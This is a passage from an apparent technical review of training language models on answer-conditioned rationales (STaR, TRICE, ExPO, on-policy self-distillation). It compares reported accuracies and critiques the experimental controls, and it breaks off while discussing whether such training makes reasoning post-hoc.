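The rationalization step raised GPT-J's accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 held-out questions, which brought it close to the accuracy of a model thirty times its size. But Zelikman and colleagues ran each version until its accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which favors whichever run fluctuates more. They also give one figure per version, and 3.7 points is only about twice the typical sampling error for a difference between two runs on a test of this size.

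The gain also depended on whether the fine-tuning texts included the worked examples before each question, as the prompts do when the model generates rationales.

| Worked examples in the training texts | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60.9% | 69.9% |
| Included | 68.8% | 72.5% |

Without the step or the examples, the loop was barely more accurate than fine-tuning on answers alone. Adding either one raised accuracy by eight or nine points, but then adding the other raised it by only about three or four more. The effects of the two changes therefore seem to overlap, and the gain from the step is more than twice as large in the top row as in the bottom row.

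The result is also harder to interpret because hinted rationales account for only half of the growth in the training pool. In the run with the rationalization step, they covered 8.5% of the training questions, or about 830. The share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%, which added about 830 more. The favorable explanation is that training on the hard questions made GPT-J a better reasoner, which then solved more questions by itself.

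A less favorable explanation is that the model may be repeating rationales it memorized. The model that writes the rationales in one round has trained on the previous round's pool, including the hinted rationales with the hints removed. If it remembers one of those rationales, it can reproduce it without the hint, and STaR then counts the question as solved unaided. The 8.5% would then understate how much of the pool began as answer-conditioned text. On a different benchmark, Phan and colleagues found that their version of STaR did memorize its rationales. Accuracy on held-out questions, where this kind of memory doesn't help, rose by less than half as much as the unaided share did.

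The same figures show that GPT-J often failed to copy the marked option. In this run it answered 21.8% of the training questions wrongly without a hint, and with a hint its rationales reached the right answer for only about two-fifths of those. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that the model gradually got worse at using hints when they dropped the worked examples after the first round. This is a natural result of training on texts with the hints removed.

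"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" also suggests why a small number of hinted rationales could matter a lot. STaR keeps the model's most confident text for each question it solves, and training on text that is already probable under the model changes its parameters little. Hinted rationales are usually less probable, so they give a stronger training signal, at least in the first round. The paper adds that the size of this effect is hard to measure because STaR restarts from the original model each time.

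### Addition and word problems

Rationalization made its clearest difference in addition. One round of fine-tuning with it raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned many lengths of sum at once, though not equally well, whereas without rationalization it did poorly on each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. STaR reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums with no working shown.

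Addition suits the method partly because the answer filter works well on sums. The hint is also unusually informative. To add 476 and 358, the model works from the right, so it first adds 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. On each line it also writes the sum so far, which is 4, then 34, then 834. A model that is given 834 can copy these partial results from the hint and has only the carries to fill in. Every sum also uses the same routine, so the model can use what it learns from one sum on the next.

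Word problems lack the last two advantages. In one GSM8K problem, Gabrielle sells 5 crates of eggs on Monday, twice as many on Tuesday, two fewer than that on Wednesday and half of Tuesday's number on Thursday. The total is 28, but the model can't work out from the total alone that she sold 10, 8 and 5 crates on the other days, and the next problem will need different operations.

On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without the rationalization step and 10.7% with it, a difference of about eight problems out of 1,319. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 5.8%. The model was failing more than 70% of the training problems, and the hint produced a passing rationale for fewer than one in a hundred of those, or 0.5% of the training set (fewer than 40 problems). The run with the step also had ten more rounds of training, so the small gain may have another cause. The GSM8K result is better evidence that GPT-J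 could not use the hint than that hinted rationales are useless for word problems.

The addition runs with and without rationalization also differed in their training schedules. With rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues began with 300 training steps per round, which made the model overfit on one-digit sums when they tried it without hints. Their best evidence that GPT-J had learned a procedure comes from a later experiment with rationalization, in which they added longer sums to the training. The model then solved many sums of nine and ten digits, although it had not trained on sums of those lengths.

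### STaR, TRICE and repeated sampling

Phan and colleagues compared STaR with TRICE, their method, which replaces a stored rationale whenever the model finds a new correct one without being shown the answer. They tested both on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard using PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized PaLM 2 model. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt, a technique called prompt tuning.

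| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on answers alone | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Tuning on human-written rationales | not tested | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four answer-blind attempts | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, learning only from correct rationales | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, learning from wrong attempts as well | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| The same, starting from human-written examples | 76.7% | 77.7% |

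TRICE beat STaR by 10.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 21.2 points on GSM8K. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the hint, because on BIG-Bench Hard both methods used the same prompt containing the answer, TRICE at the start and STaR whenever the model failed. The methods differ mainly in how long they keep using a rationale. By the end of STaR's last round, the model had at least a 94% chance, on average, of reproducing a stored rationale word for word. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR also did worse than tuning on answers alone, although it had done better on CommonsenseQA. Phan and colleagues think this is because most BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions.

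Learning from wrong attempts accounts for nearly half of TRICE's lead on BIG-Bench Hard. The effect was largest on a yes-or-no puzzle about who is lying, where TRICE scored 99% with wrong attempts and 51% without them. STaR and rejection sampling both scored 48%. Zelikman and colleagues had listed two-way questions like these as a limitation of STaR, because the answer filter is weak on them.

Rejection sampling is the more relevant comparison, since its rationales never come from a prompt that contains the answer. It beat STaR on both benchmarks, and on GSM8K it also beat TRICE by 3.2 points, although Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperforms it. But it learned more slowly, because they gave it a quarter as many questions per batch to keep the amount of computation equal.

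The GSM8K figures may not involve hints. TRICE's starting prompt for GSM8K left out the answer, and Phan and colleagues say STaR's fallback rationales came from the same source as TRICE's starting ones. If that holds for GSM8K, STaR's fallback rationales were also written without the answer. The low score would then reflect memorization and a pool that left out 20% of the problems, not the quality of hinted reasoning.

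### Gains that do not carry over

Training on these rationales can raise accuracy on familiar questions while lowering it on others. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare two responses to a request, write its reasoning and name the better one. Developers use such models, called reward models, to train other models. In one version, the model judged each pair without being told the verdict, and the researchers kept the rationales that ended in the right one. In another, called the "rationalizer", they stated the verdict in the prompt and asked why that response was better.

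They trained each version in three rounds, using a new third of the data each time. One dataset, UltraFeedback, covers general requests, and the other, UltraInteract, covers mathematics, code and logic. They then tested the models on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Every score is based on majority votes over 32 samples, and guessing would give 50%.

| Version | UltraFeedback | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench after UltraInteract |
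|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Answer-blind, round 3 | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Rationalizer, round 1 | 73.1% | 75.8% | 85.1% | 68.6% |
| Rationalizer, round 2 | 73.6% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Rationalizer, round 3 | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

The rationalizer version did much better than the answer-blind one on pairs like those in training. On RewardBench, however, the rationalizer version got worse with every round and ended not far above guessing after training on UltraInteract. A third version, which learned from both correct and incorrect answer-blind rationales, matched the rationalizer on pairs like those in training and reached 82.6% and 79.2% on RewardBench, with no comparable loss. Reaching the rationalizer's accuracy on the training-like pairs therefore did not require putting the verdict in the prompt.

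Mahan and colleagues suspect a distribution mismatch, in which the model learns to produce explanations unlike its own for familiar cases but writes something different on new ones. This is close to the train-inference mismatch that critics describe. However, the paper's training settings allow a simpler explanation. Mahan and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, twenty times as high for the rationalizer version as for the answer-blind version. Larger adjustments can by themselves improve the fit to the training data and damage other abilities. The answer-blind version barely moved from its starting point on UltraFeedback, as one would expect if its learning rate was too low. The rationalizer version could also learn from every pair, including those that the model misjudged.

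They also tested whether stronger models write better rationales. They say the rationales went through rejection sampling, so the experiment probably concerns rationales written without seeing the answer. In the first round, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rationales from itself, Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4. After that, it trained on its own.

| Writer in round 1 | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 |
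|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 68.6%, 67.7%, 67.4% | 77.3%, 77.6%, 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5%, 70.1%, 69.6% | 77.1%, 68.8%, 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 62.9%, 68.6%, 71.7% | 69.6%, 75.6%, 78.3% |

Training on GPT-4's rationales made the model worse at first, and it recovered by training on its own rationales. Rationales from the 70-billion-parameter model helped a little on familiar pairs, but RewardBench accuracy later fell by almost 14 points. Training on rationales written without seeing the verdict can evidently also hurt performance on other data, so the rationalizer's decline on RewardBench is not clear evidence against answer-conditioned text. The difference between the model and the writer of its rationales can't fully explain the fall either, because it happened in the rounds when the model was training on its own rationales.

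### Problems the model cannot solve

The strongest result in favor of answer-conditioned rationales is in *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. *ExPO* uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the better attempts more probable. If all the attempts are wrong, only a penalty for moving away from the original model remains, and it pushes the model back toward where it started.

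ExPO fills the gap with a "self-explanation", which the model writes from a prompt containing the question and the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that a good training text should meet two conditions, both of them comparisons with some other text for the same question:

1. The model is more likely to write it: p(r₁, y₁ | x) > p(r₂, y₂ | x).
2. Its rationale makes the correct answer y more likely: p(y | x, r₁) > p(y | x, r₂).

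The second condition follows from the goal of training, because moving probability from r₂ to r₁ makes a correct answer more likely whenever r₁ leads to one more often than r₂ does. A text that just states the answer would satisfy this condition best, as with Lin and colleagues' utility.

The argument for the first condition starts from a small training step on one correct text. To a first approximation, the resulting improvement is the overlap between the direction of that step and the direction that would raise accuracy fastest. Zhou and colleagues split the overlap into a part that comes from the text itself and a part that comes from all other texts. The first part is proportional to

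p(r, y | x) · ‖∇ log p(r, y | x)‖²

so it is tiny if the model would almost never write the text. They argue that the second part is negligible because, in a model with billions of parameters, the changes that favor two different texts will rarely point the same way. But the second part includes the effect of training on one question on the model's success with others. If it really were negligible, training would not help with new problems at all, and ExPO does help with them. The derivation therefore makes the first condition plausible without establishing it, and the condition rests mainly on the experiments.

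Self-explanations are a compromise that meets the conditions. The prompt for one differs from the ordinary prompt by only a few tokens, so the text stays close to the model's usual writing. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, self-explanations were much more probable under the model than expert solutions. Asked to compute 9!/8!, for example, the expert writes out the two products and cancels them in one line, while the model defines the factorial, notes that 9! = 9 × 8! and then divides. GPT-4o graded the steps and marked more of them correct in self-explanations than in the model's unaided attempts. Zhou and colleagues also prove that self-explanations lead to the correct answer at least as often as those attempts on average. Their proof uses the same inequality as Lin and colleagues, and it also applies Bayes' rule to a prompted model, which may not obey it.

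The first experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one text over another. The rejected text was an unaided attempt, and the preferred one was either a self-explanation or an expert solution. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. When the training texts were fixed at the start, Qwen solved 54.3% of the MATH problems after training on self-explanations and 43.7% after training on expert solutions. When the researchers renewed the texts during training, the figures were 60.4% and 49.3%. Self-explanations gave better results in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and two benchmarks. The exception was a Llama model on MATH, which solved 53.6% of the problems after training on expert solutions and 50.2% after training on self-explanations.

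One explanation for why expert solutions work poorly as training data is that the model initially assigns them a very low probability. A tiny increase in that probability is enough to satisfy the preference objective, so the training loss falls almost to zero before the model has learned to write similar solutions.

The GRPO experiments added a term that makes the self-explanation and the correct answer more probable, and compared it with a term that does the same for expert solutions. The table gives results for Qwen on the MATH test problems, from the easiest level to the hardest.

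| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with expert solutions, 4 attempts | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with self-explanations, 4 attempts | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Original model, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

About 80% of the additional problems solved with self-explanations came from the two hardest levels. On the hardest level, the trained model solved more than twice as many problems in four attempts as the original model did in 128. Training therefore did more than help the model solve the same problems more often.

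Because the runs with self-explanations and those with expert solutions covered the same questions, better coverage can explain why both beat plain GRPO but not why self-explanations beat correct expert solutions. The most likely reason is that the self-explanations were closer to what the model would write, although the experiment doesn't separate closeness from length or level of detail. It also doesn't show that writing from the answer was the best way to get that closeness, because no run covered the same questions with correct rationales written without seeing the answer.

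Unlike STaR, ExPO keeps rewarding the model's unaided attempts while it learns from the explanations. Zhou and colleagues think this stops the model from merely imitating flawed explanations, and they suggest gradually reducing the explanations' weight during training. Their results come from 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of math problems, so they may not hold for training without such rewards or for much stronger models.

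### Coverage, quantity or better reasoning

A hinted rationale could raise accuracy in three ways. It adds a hard question that would otherwise be left out of training, it enlarges the training set, and it may contain better reasoning than the model would otherwise have learned from. In STaR, all three occur together. Researchers could separate them by replacing the hinted rationales with other material while keeping the learning rate and the number of training steps fixed.

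| Replacement for the hinted rationales | What the hinted version's remaining lead would show |
|---|---|
| The same number of extra answer-blind rationales for questions the model already solves | The gain is not just a matter of quantity |
| The same hard questions with their answers and a fixed, empty sentence as the rationale | The text of the rationale matters, not just the question and its answer |
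| Correct answer-blind rationales for the same hard questions | Writing from the answer produces better training text than searching for it |

The second replacement matters because the training texts include the correct answer. Training on answers alone greatly raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so some of the step's 3.7-point gain could come from learning the answers to 830 more questions, regardless of the rationales' content. A scrambled rationale would be a useful variant, given what Wadhwa and colleagues found about shuffled explanations.

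Zelikman and colleagues ran none of these controls, and their test of higher-temperature sampling changed the coverage, quantity and quality of the reasoning at once. Rejection sampling in TRICE resembles the third replacement but differs from STaR in how it reuses rationales. Recent comparisons on newer models come closer to these controls. Peng and colleagues' test on open-ended tasks slightly favored answer-blind rationales, and Lee and colleagues, who used matched pairs, state in their title that answer-conditioned rationales degrade distillation. Both results count against the claim that writing from the answer produces better reasoning. They don't rule out a benefit from coverage, because a matched comparison leaves out every problem the model answers correctly only with the hint.

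The third control is hard to run where it matters most, on problems the model never solves. The model has no correct rationales written without seeing the answer for these problems, and rationales from a stronger model differ in style, as the results with GPT-4 illustrate. Problems that the model solves very rarely are a practical substitute. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct rationale, which researchers could compare with a hinted one for the same problem.

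## What an answer-informed teacher does to a model's deliberation

A stronger model's rationales differ in style from the student's own, and a model that writes from a known answer may leave out the search for it. On-policy self-distillation avoids both problems because the model trains on attempts it wrote without the answer. A copy of the model that has seen the solution scores these attempts, and the solution affects only those scores. Researchers disagree about how the scores affect deliberation, meaning the doubting, checking and changing of approach that reasoning models do before they answer.

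### How the method works

Zhao and colleagues developed the method for mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The student, which is the model in training, gets a problem and writes one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model frozen at its starting parameters, gets the problem, the worked solution and a request to solve the problem using its own approach.
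3. Instead of letting the teacher write, the researchers place the student's attempt after this prompt. At every position, they record the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token.
4. They record the student's probabilities at the same positions.
5. They adjust the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, the teacher's prompt also contains the derivative, 6x + 2, and its value there, 14. The distance between the two sets of probabilities at one position is

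D = Σ_v p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reducing it raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favors more than the student does and lowers the probability of the others.

Zhao and colleagues call the teacher's task rationalization and, like Lin and colleagues, expect it to be easier than finding the answer. As in STaR's rationalization step, the same model is both teacher and learner, and the learner doesn't see the answer. But here the teacher only scores text that the learner wrote, while in STaR the informed model writes a rationale for the learner to imitate. There is therefore no answer-conditioned rationale to filter, and an attempt that ends in a wrong answer still produces a training signal at every token. The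 teacher also gets a full solution, not just the answer.

### What the score for one token measures

In one version of the method, the student's reward for writing the token r_t is

log p_T(r_t | x, s, r_<t) − log p_S(r_t | x, r_<t)

where x is the question, s is the worked solution and r_<t is the attempt so far. Before training changes the student, both probabilities come from the same parameters. The reward is then the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, given the question and the attempt so far. This quantity is the logarithm of how many times more likely the token becomes once the solution is in the prompt. It is zero if the solution makes no difference and negative if the solution makes the token less likely.

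Suppose that a student has just finished a line of algebra and that only three tokens can come next. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Student, without the solution | Teacher, with the solution | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 50% | 70% | +0.49 bits |
| "Then" | 30% | 25% | −0.26 bits |
| "Wait" | 20% | 5% | −2.00 bits |

Seeing the solution lowers the teacher's probability of writing "Wait" at this point in the attempt from 20% to 5%, and training moves the student toward 5%. If an attempt contained ten such points and the student came to match the teacher at all of them, its chance of writing "Wait" at least once would fall from about 89% to 40%.

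Making "Wait" less likely helps if the algebra is right, because the student stops rechecking its work unnecessarily. If the algebra is wrong, a useful teacher would make "Wait" more likely. The negative score can mean that this line needs no recheck, or only that a writer who has the solution seldom rechecks. Trajectory anchoring compares only the overall uncertainty of the same two predictions, so it can't separate these cases either.

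*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* tests whether the teacher can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The researchers cut 200 attempts per model twice, once before the first error and once after it, and asked Qwen3 models of three sizes whether the reasoning was correct so far. Even with the worked solution, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed excerpts. The same models were good at using the solution to finish a flawed attempt. The 4-billion-parameter model recovered 88.5% of the time with the solution and 66.0% without it. A teacher can therefore reach the right answer without locating the student's mistake. The models' stated verdicts may differ from what their token probabilities reflect, but the probabilities did little better. In most settings, the teacher and student diverged about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect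 ones.

Zhao and colleagues also measured where the teacher's corrections fall, comparing mathematical tokens with "style" words such as "wait", "maybe", "perhaps", "so" and "therefore". When both copies of Qwen3-8B were in thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long deliberation before its answer, the average divergence was 0.42 on style words and 0.04 on mathematical tokens, in a sample of only ten problems. Because style words dominated the signal, they capped how much any one vocabulary item could contribute.

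### The first gains

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 100 steps and tested them on three mathematics competitions. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
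| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The smallest model gained more than five points by step 100, and the larger two gained 0.2 and 1.6. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, that choosing the best checkpoint inflates such scores. They add that each of AIME's thirty questions is worth more than three points, and that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues themselves report that training for more than 100 steps can make performance collapse.

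Self-distillation is attractive because it takes little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran it and GRPO for 50 steps each on Qwen3-1.7B. Self-distillation raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 hours of GPU time, while GRPO raised it to 37.1% in 114 hours.

The gains in the table may come from the teacher's thinking mode as well as from the solution in its prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' main runs, the student wrote its attempts with thinking mode off, while the teacher scored them with thinking mode on. Li and colleagues repeated this setup on the same three sizes of model, and average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they took the solution out of the teacher's prompt, accuracy still rose to 55.4%. They conclude that the student mainly learned the teacher's mode of reasoning.

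*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* includes a similar comparison, repeated with three training seeds. In tests with thinking mode off, students whose teacher had only the problem outscored those whose teacher also had the solution at step 100, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. With thinking mode on, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the differences were small and mixed.

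### Models that already deliberate

The solution's effect is easiest to isolate when the teacher and student use the same mode. Without the solution, the teacher would start out identical to the student and teach it nothing, so any change must come from what the teacher's prompt adds. With thinking mode on for both, Li and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, while the average response grew from about 18,000 tokens to 21,250. The audit found a similar loss of 1.9 to 3.6 points at step 100, depending on the model. On the training questions, however, the solution raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.4 points after about 16 passes, so the student had learned something about those questions that did not help it with new ones.

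Robert and Qader cite follow-up work in which thinking models lost up to 17% of their accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, and the effects were similar outside the training domain. One proposed cause is that the teacher discourages the student from reconsidering, just as the scorer marked down "But wait" when it could see the answer.

Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, counted deliberation tokens such as "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Maybe" in responses to AIME problems over the course of training. Nearly all of them became less common in Qwen3-8B's responses. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, "Wait" rose from about 34,000 occurrences to 83,000 while the other tokens became rarer. Shen and colleagues regard the rise as degenerate repetition. Accuracy fell in both models, but the simple explanation that the teacher suppresses doubt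 fits only Qwen3-8B. A count of "Wait" can't measure deliberation by itself, because a model can write the word without reconsidering anything.

Li and colleagues found that training with a teacher that has the worked solution can make a model write "wait" in more or fewer of its responses, depending on whether the teacher's thinking mode is on. Before training, 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's responses with thinking mode off contained "wait". This fell to 18.2% after training with a teacher that also had thinking mode off, and rose to 47.0% after training with a teacher that had it on.

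A teacher with the solution gave a lower probability than the student to 61.0% of the student's tokens when the student was a reasoning model, compared with 44.1% when it was an ordinary instruction-following model. The average divergence was about the same for both. This fits the idea that deliberation contains more text that is less likely given the solution, though the percentages don't show which tokens the teacher scored lower.

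Shen and colleagues think that the solution teaches shortcuts. To test this, they added a third copy of the model, which had the solution but not the question. They split the teacher's correction into the part this copy would also make and the remainder:

log p_T − log p_S = (log p_ref − log p_S) + (log p_T − log p_ref)

The last bracket is also a pointwise mutual information, between the token and the question, given the solution. Shen and colleagues regard it as the part that could help a student that doesn't have the solution. They found that the solution-only part was larger than the whole correction and pointed in nearly the same direction, while the remainder often opposed it.

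The sizes of the two parts are less informative than they seem, because a copy without the question predicts any text about that question badly. Suppose the student gives a token 20%, the teacher 15% and the copy without the question 2%. The total correction of −0.4 bits then splits into a solution-only part of −3.3 bits and a remainder of +2.9 bits. The solution-only part is eight times as large as the total, even though the solution hardly changed the teacher's prediction. Still, a version of the method that removes the solution-only part kept accuracy above its starting level in the audit, so the split seems to isolate something harmful.

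A model can also lose variety while its average accuracy rises. Suppose training raises its success rate on one problem from 50% to 80% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0%. Its average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 40%, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts falls from about 67% to 50%. Robert and Qader therefore recommend reporting both figures.

When the teacher had only the final answer, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy rose from 34.0% to 35.7% after 50 steps, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 59.2% to 53.3%. That drop is about seven problems out of 120 in a single training run. When the teacher had the full solution, both figures rose slightly after 100 steps, so the method does not always reduce variety.

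### Which part of the teacher's prompt matters

Li and colleagues gave one teacher the full solution in its prompt, another only the final answer, and a third a different problem with its solution. They averaged the results over five models, with matched modes, and repeated the experiment with student attempts of up to 256 and up to 1,024 tokens. The last two columns are for the longer attempts.

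| Teacher's prompt | Accuracy, 256-token attempts | Accuracy, 1,024-token attempts | Solved at least once in eight | Average response length in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6% | 49.6% | 70.5% | 14,400 tokens |
| Full solution | 50.5% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 16,400 tokens |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9% | 48.5% | 67.7% | 18,000 tokens |
| Final answer only | 45.9% | 44.6% | 65.7% | 17,700 tokens |

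With the longer attempts, a solution to the wrong problem gave about the same average accuracy as a solution to the right one, and the correct final answer gave the lowest. This is surprising if the teacher helps by revealing something about the problem. The comparison is imperfect because only the full-solution prompt encourages the teacher to explore different approaches and backtrack.

Responses grew longer with all three teachers, so the final answer is not the only cause. In the two thinking models that Li and colleagues report separately, the answer-only teacher lengthened responses the most. Qwen3-1.7B's responses grew from 18,600 tokens to 26,500 with that teacher and to about 22,400 with the teacher that saw the full solution, and accuracy hardly changed.

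Li and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a known answer can act as an instruction to reconsider the student's reasoning. This is plausible, because a teacher with a number but no derivation has no particular solution to steer the student toward and may favor more checking. Another possible explanation is that training damages the model's ability to finish. The student's training attempts stop at 1,024 tokens, so training never covers the end of a response that runs to 18,000. In an extreme case, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 80.6% to zero after training with the full solution, and its responses averaged 81,920 tokens, the maximum allowed. Counting how many responses reach a final answer, and how many change course on the way, would help distinguish extra checking from a failure to stop.

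They also gave the teacher wrong answers. One rule replaced each whole-number answer n with 10n + 1, so that 42 became 421. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 42.2% after training with the wrong answers and to 39.9% with the correct ones. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter thinking model, fell from 63.5% to 58.9% with the wrong answers and to 57.4% with the correct ones. These results don't support the idea that the gain comes from the answer being correct. They also don't prove that the answer has no influence, because these were single runs and the teacher could in principle undo the rule.

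Giving the teacher a whole wrong solution may do more harm than giving it only a wrong final answer. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, sampled 32 attempts per problem and put one that reached the most common answer into the teacher's prompt. Training helped most on problems where that answer was right but the model was unsure of it, and made the model worse on problems where it was confidently wrong.

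A teacher whose predictions change more when it sees the solution does not always teach more, though one might expect it to if the solution were the source of the benefit. Li and colleagues measured the divergence between teacher and student before training, averaged over ten models. It was 0.016 with the final answer, 0.054 with an unrelated solution, 0.108 with the full solution and 0.179 with the full solution plus a long rationale. But adding the long rationale lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8% and barely changed OLMo-3's. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, adding the solution shifted a thinking teacher's scores nearly twice as much on attempts written in thinking mode as on attempts written without thinking mode, but training on the latter produced the largest lasting gains.

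### From scored attempts to written rationales

The two kinds of training are closer than they look. Suppose the informed copy writes whole rationales, with probability q(r | x, s), and the student fine-tunes on them. On average, this training reduces the divergence between q and the student's distribution p, which splits into one term per token:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_t E_{r_<t ~ q} [ KL( q(· | x, s, r_<t) ‖ p(· | x, r_<t) ) ]

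Self-distillation reduces the same kind of term, but the text so far, r_<t, comes from the student instead of the informed copy. If the informed copy gives "Wait" a probability of 5% at some point, its rationales will contain "Wait" there about 5% of the time, and fine-tuning will push the student toward that probability. An answer filter changes which rationales survive but doesn't specifically restore the missing expressions of doubt.

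It still matters who writes the text. A student's own attempts contain its mistakes, and the teacher has to score what follows them. A rationale written from the solution will contain fewer mistakes, so the student has fewer chances to learn how to recover from one. But such a rationale is complete, so the student isn't trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of a much longer response. The effects of a mismatch between thinking modes also don't apply to methods that use one mode throughout.

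In the audit, seeing the solution raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2% on hard problems that Qwen3 models had failed in twelve attempts. But across the improved responses from all three model sizes, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution, and judges considered only 45.7% to be self-contained derivations. STaR also uses its hint on problems the model has failed, although that hint contains no solution to copy.

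In the other experiment, the teacher had the solution and a note about the student's first error, and wrote a corrected continuation from that point. The researchers kept only continuations that were correct and self-contained, a stricter filter than STaR's, and fine-tuned the student on them. The student became better at predicting the corrections but no better at recovering from errors on its own. When corrections replaced self-distillation entirely, accuracy on five competition tests fell 7.3 points below its starting level for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points below for the 8-billion one. The pilot trained on about a hundred questions or fewer per model and tested recovery on at most 25, most of which the model could already solve.

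Gkountouras and colleagues compared two ways of training an instruction-following Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the same 83 competition problems. Fine-tuning on the model's shortest correct solution to each problem raised its accuracy on those problems from 66.0% to 70.0%. Training on attempts scored by a teacher that had a verified correct solution in its prompt raised it to 76.9%. The model had written all of the solutions without seeing the answer, so the comparison doesn't test rationales written from a known answer. The second method also had more training material, since the teacher scored 32 attempts per problem and fine-tuning used one solution.

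The risk to deliberation depends on how much a model already does. GPT-J's rationales in the original STaR experiments were a sentence or two long, so rationalization had little deliberation to remove. The concern applies more directly to reasoning models fine-tuned on reverse chain-of-thought text, such as Qwen3-8B in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Lost deliberation is one possible reason for that model's lower AIME score.

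## Does the training loosen the link between reasoning and conclusion?

A model that deliberates less can still base its answer on whatever reasoning it writes. But training on rationales written from a known answer could weaken that connection too. If the training teaches a model to give the right answer regardless of the reasoning before it, the model's own rationales become post-hoc rationalizations, even though it writes them before the answer and without being shown a hint.

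### Two ways to get the answer

For a text that contains a rationale r and then an answer y, the training loss splits into two terms:

−log p(r, y | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to study how small models learn from reasoning. The first term falls as the model assigns the rationale a higher probability given the question. The second falls as it assigns the answer a higher probability given the question and the rationale. Because the question is still in the context when the model answers, the model can lower the second term either by learning to get the answer from the rationale or by learning to get it from the question and ignore the rationale.

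Whether a model does better by ignoring the rationale or relying on it depends on the rationales. Suppose a model that ignores the rationale gives a 60% probability to the correct option of a five-option question. The table uses invented numbers to compare it with a model that relies only on the rationale.

| The rationale supports | Probability and loss when relying on the rationale | Probability and loss when ignoring it |
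|---|---|---|
| The correct option | 99%, 0.01 bits | 60%, 0.74 bits |
| No option in particular | 20%, 2.32 bits | 60%, 0.74 bits |
| A different option | 2%, 5.64 bits | 60%, 0.74 bits |

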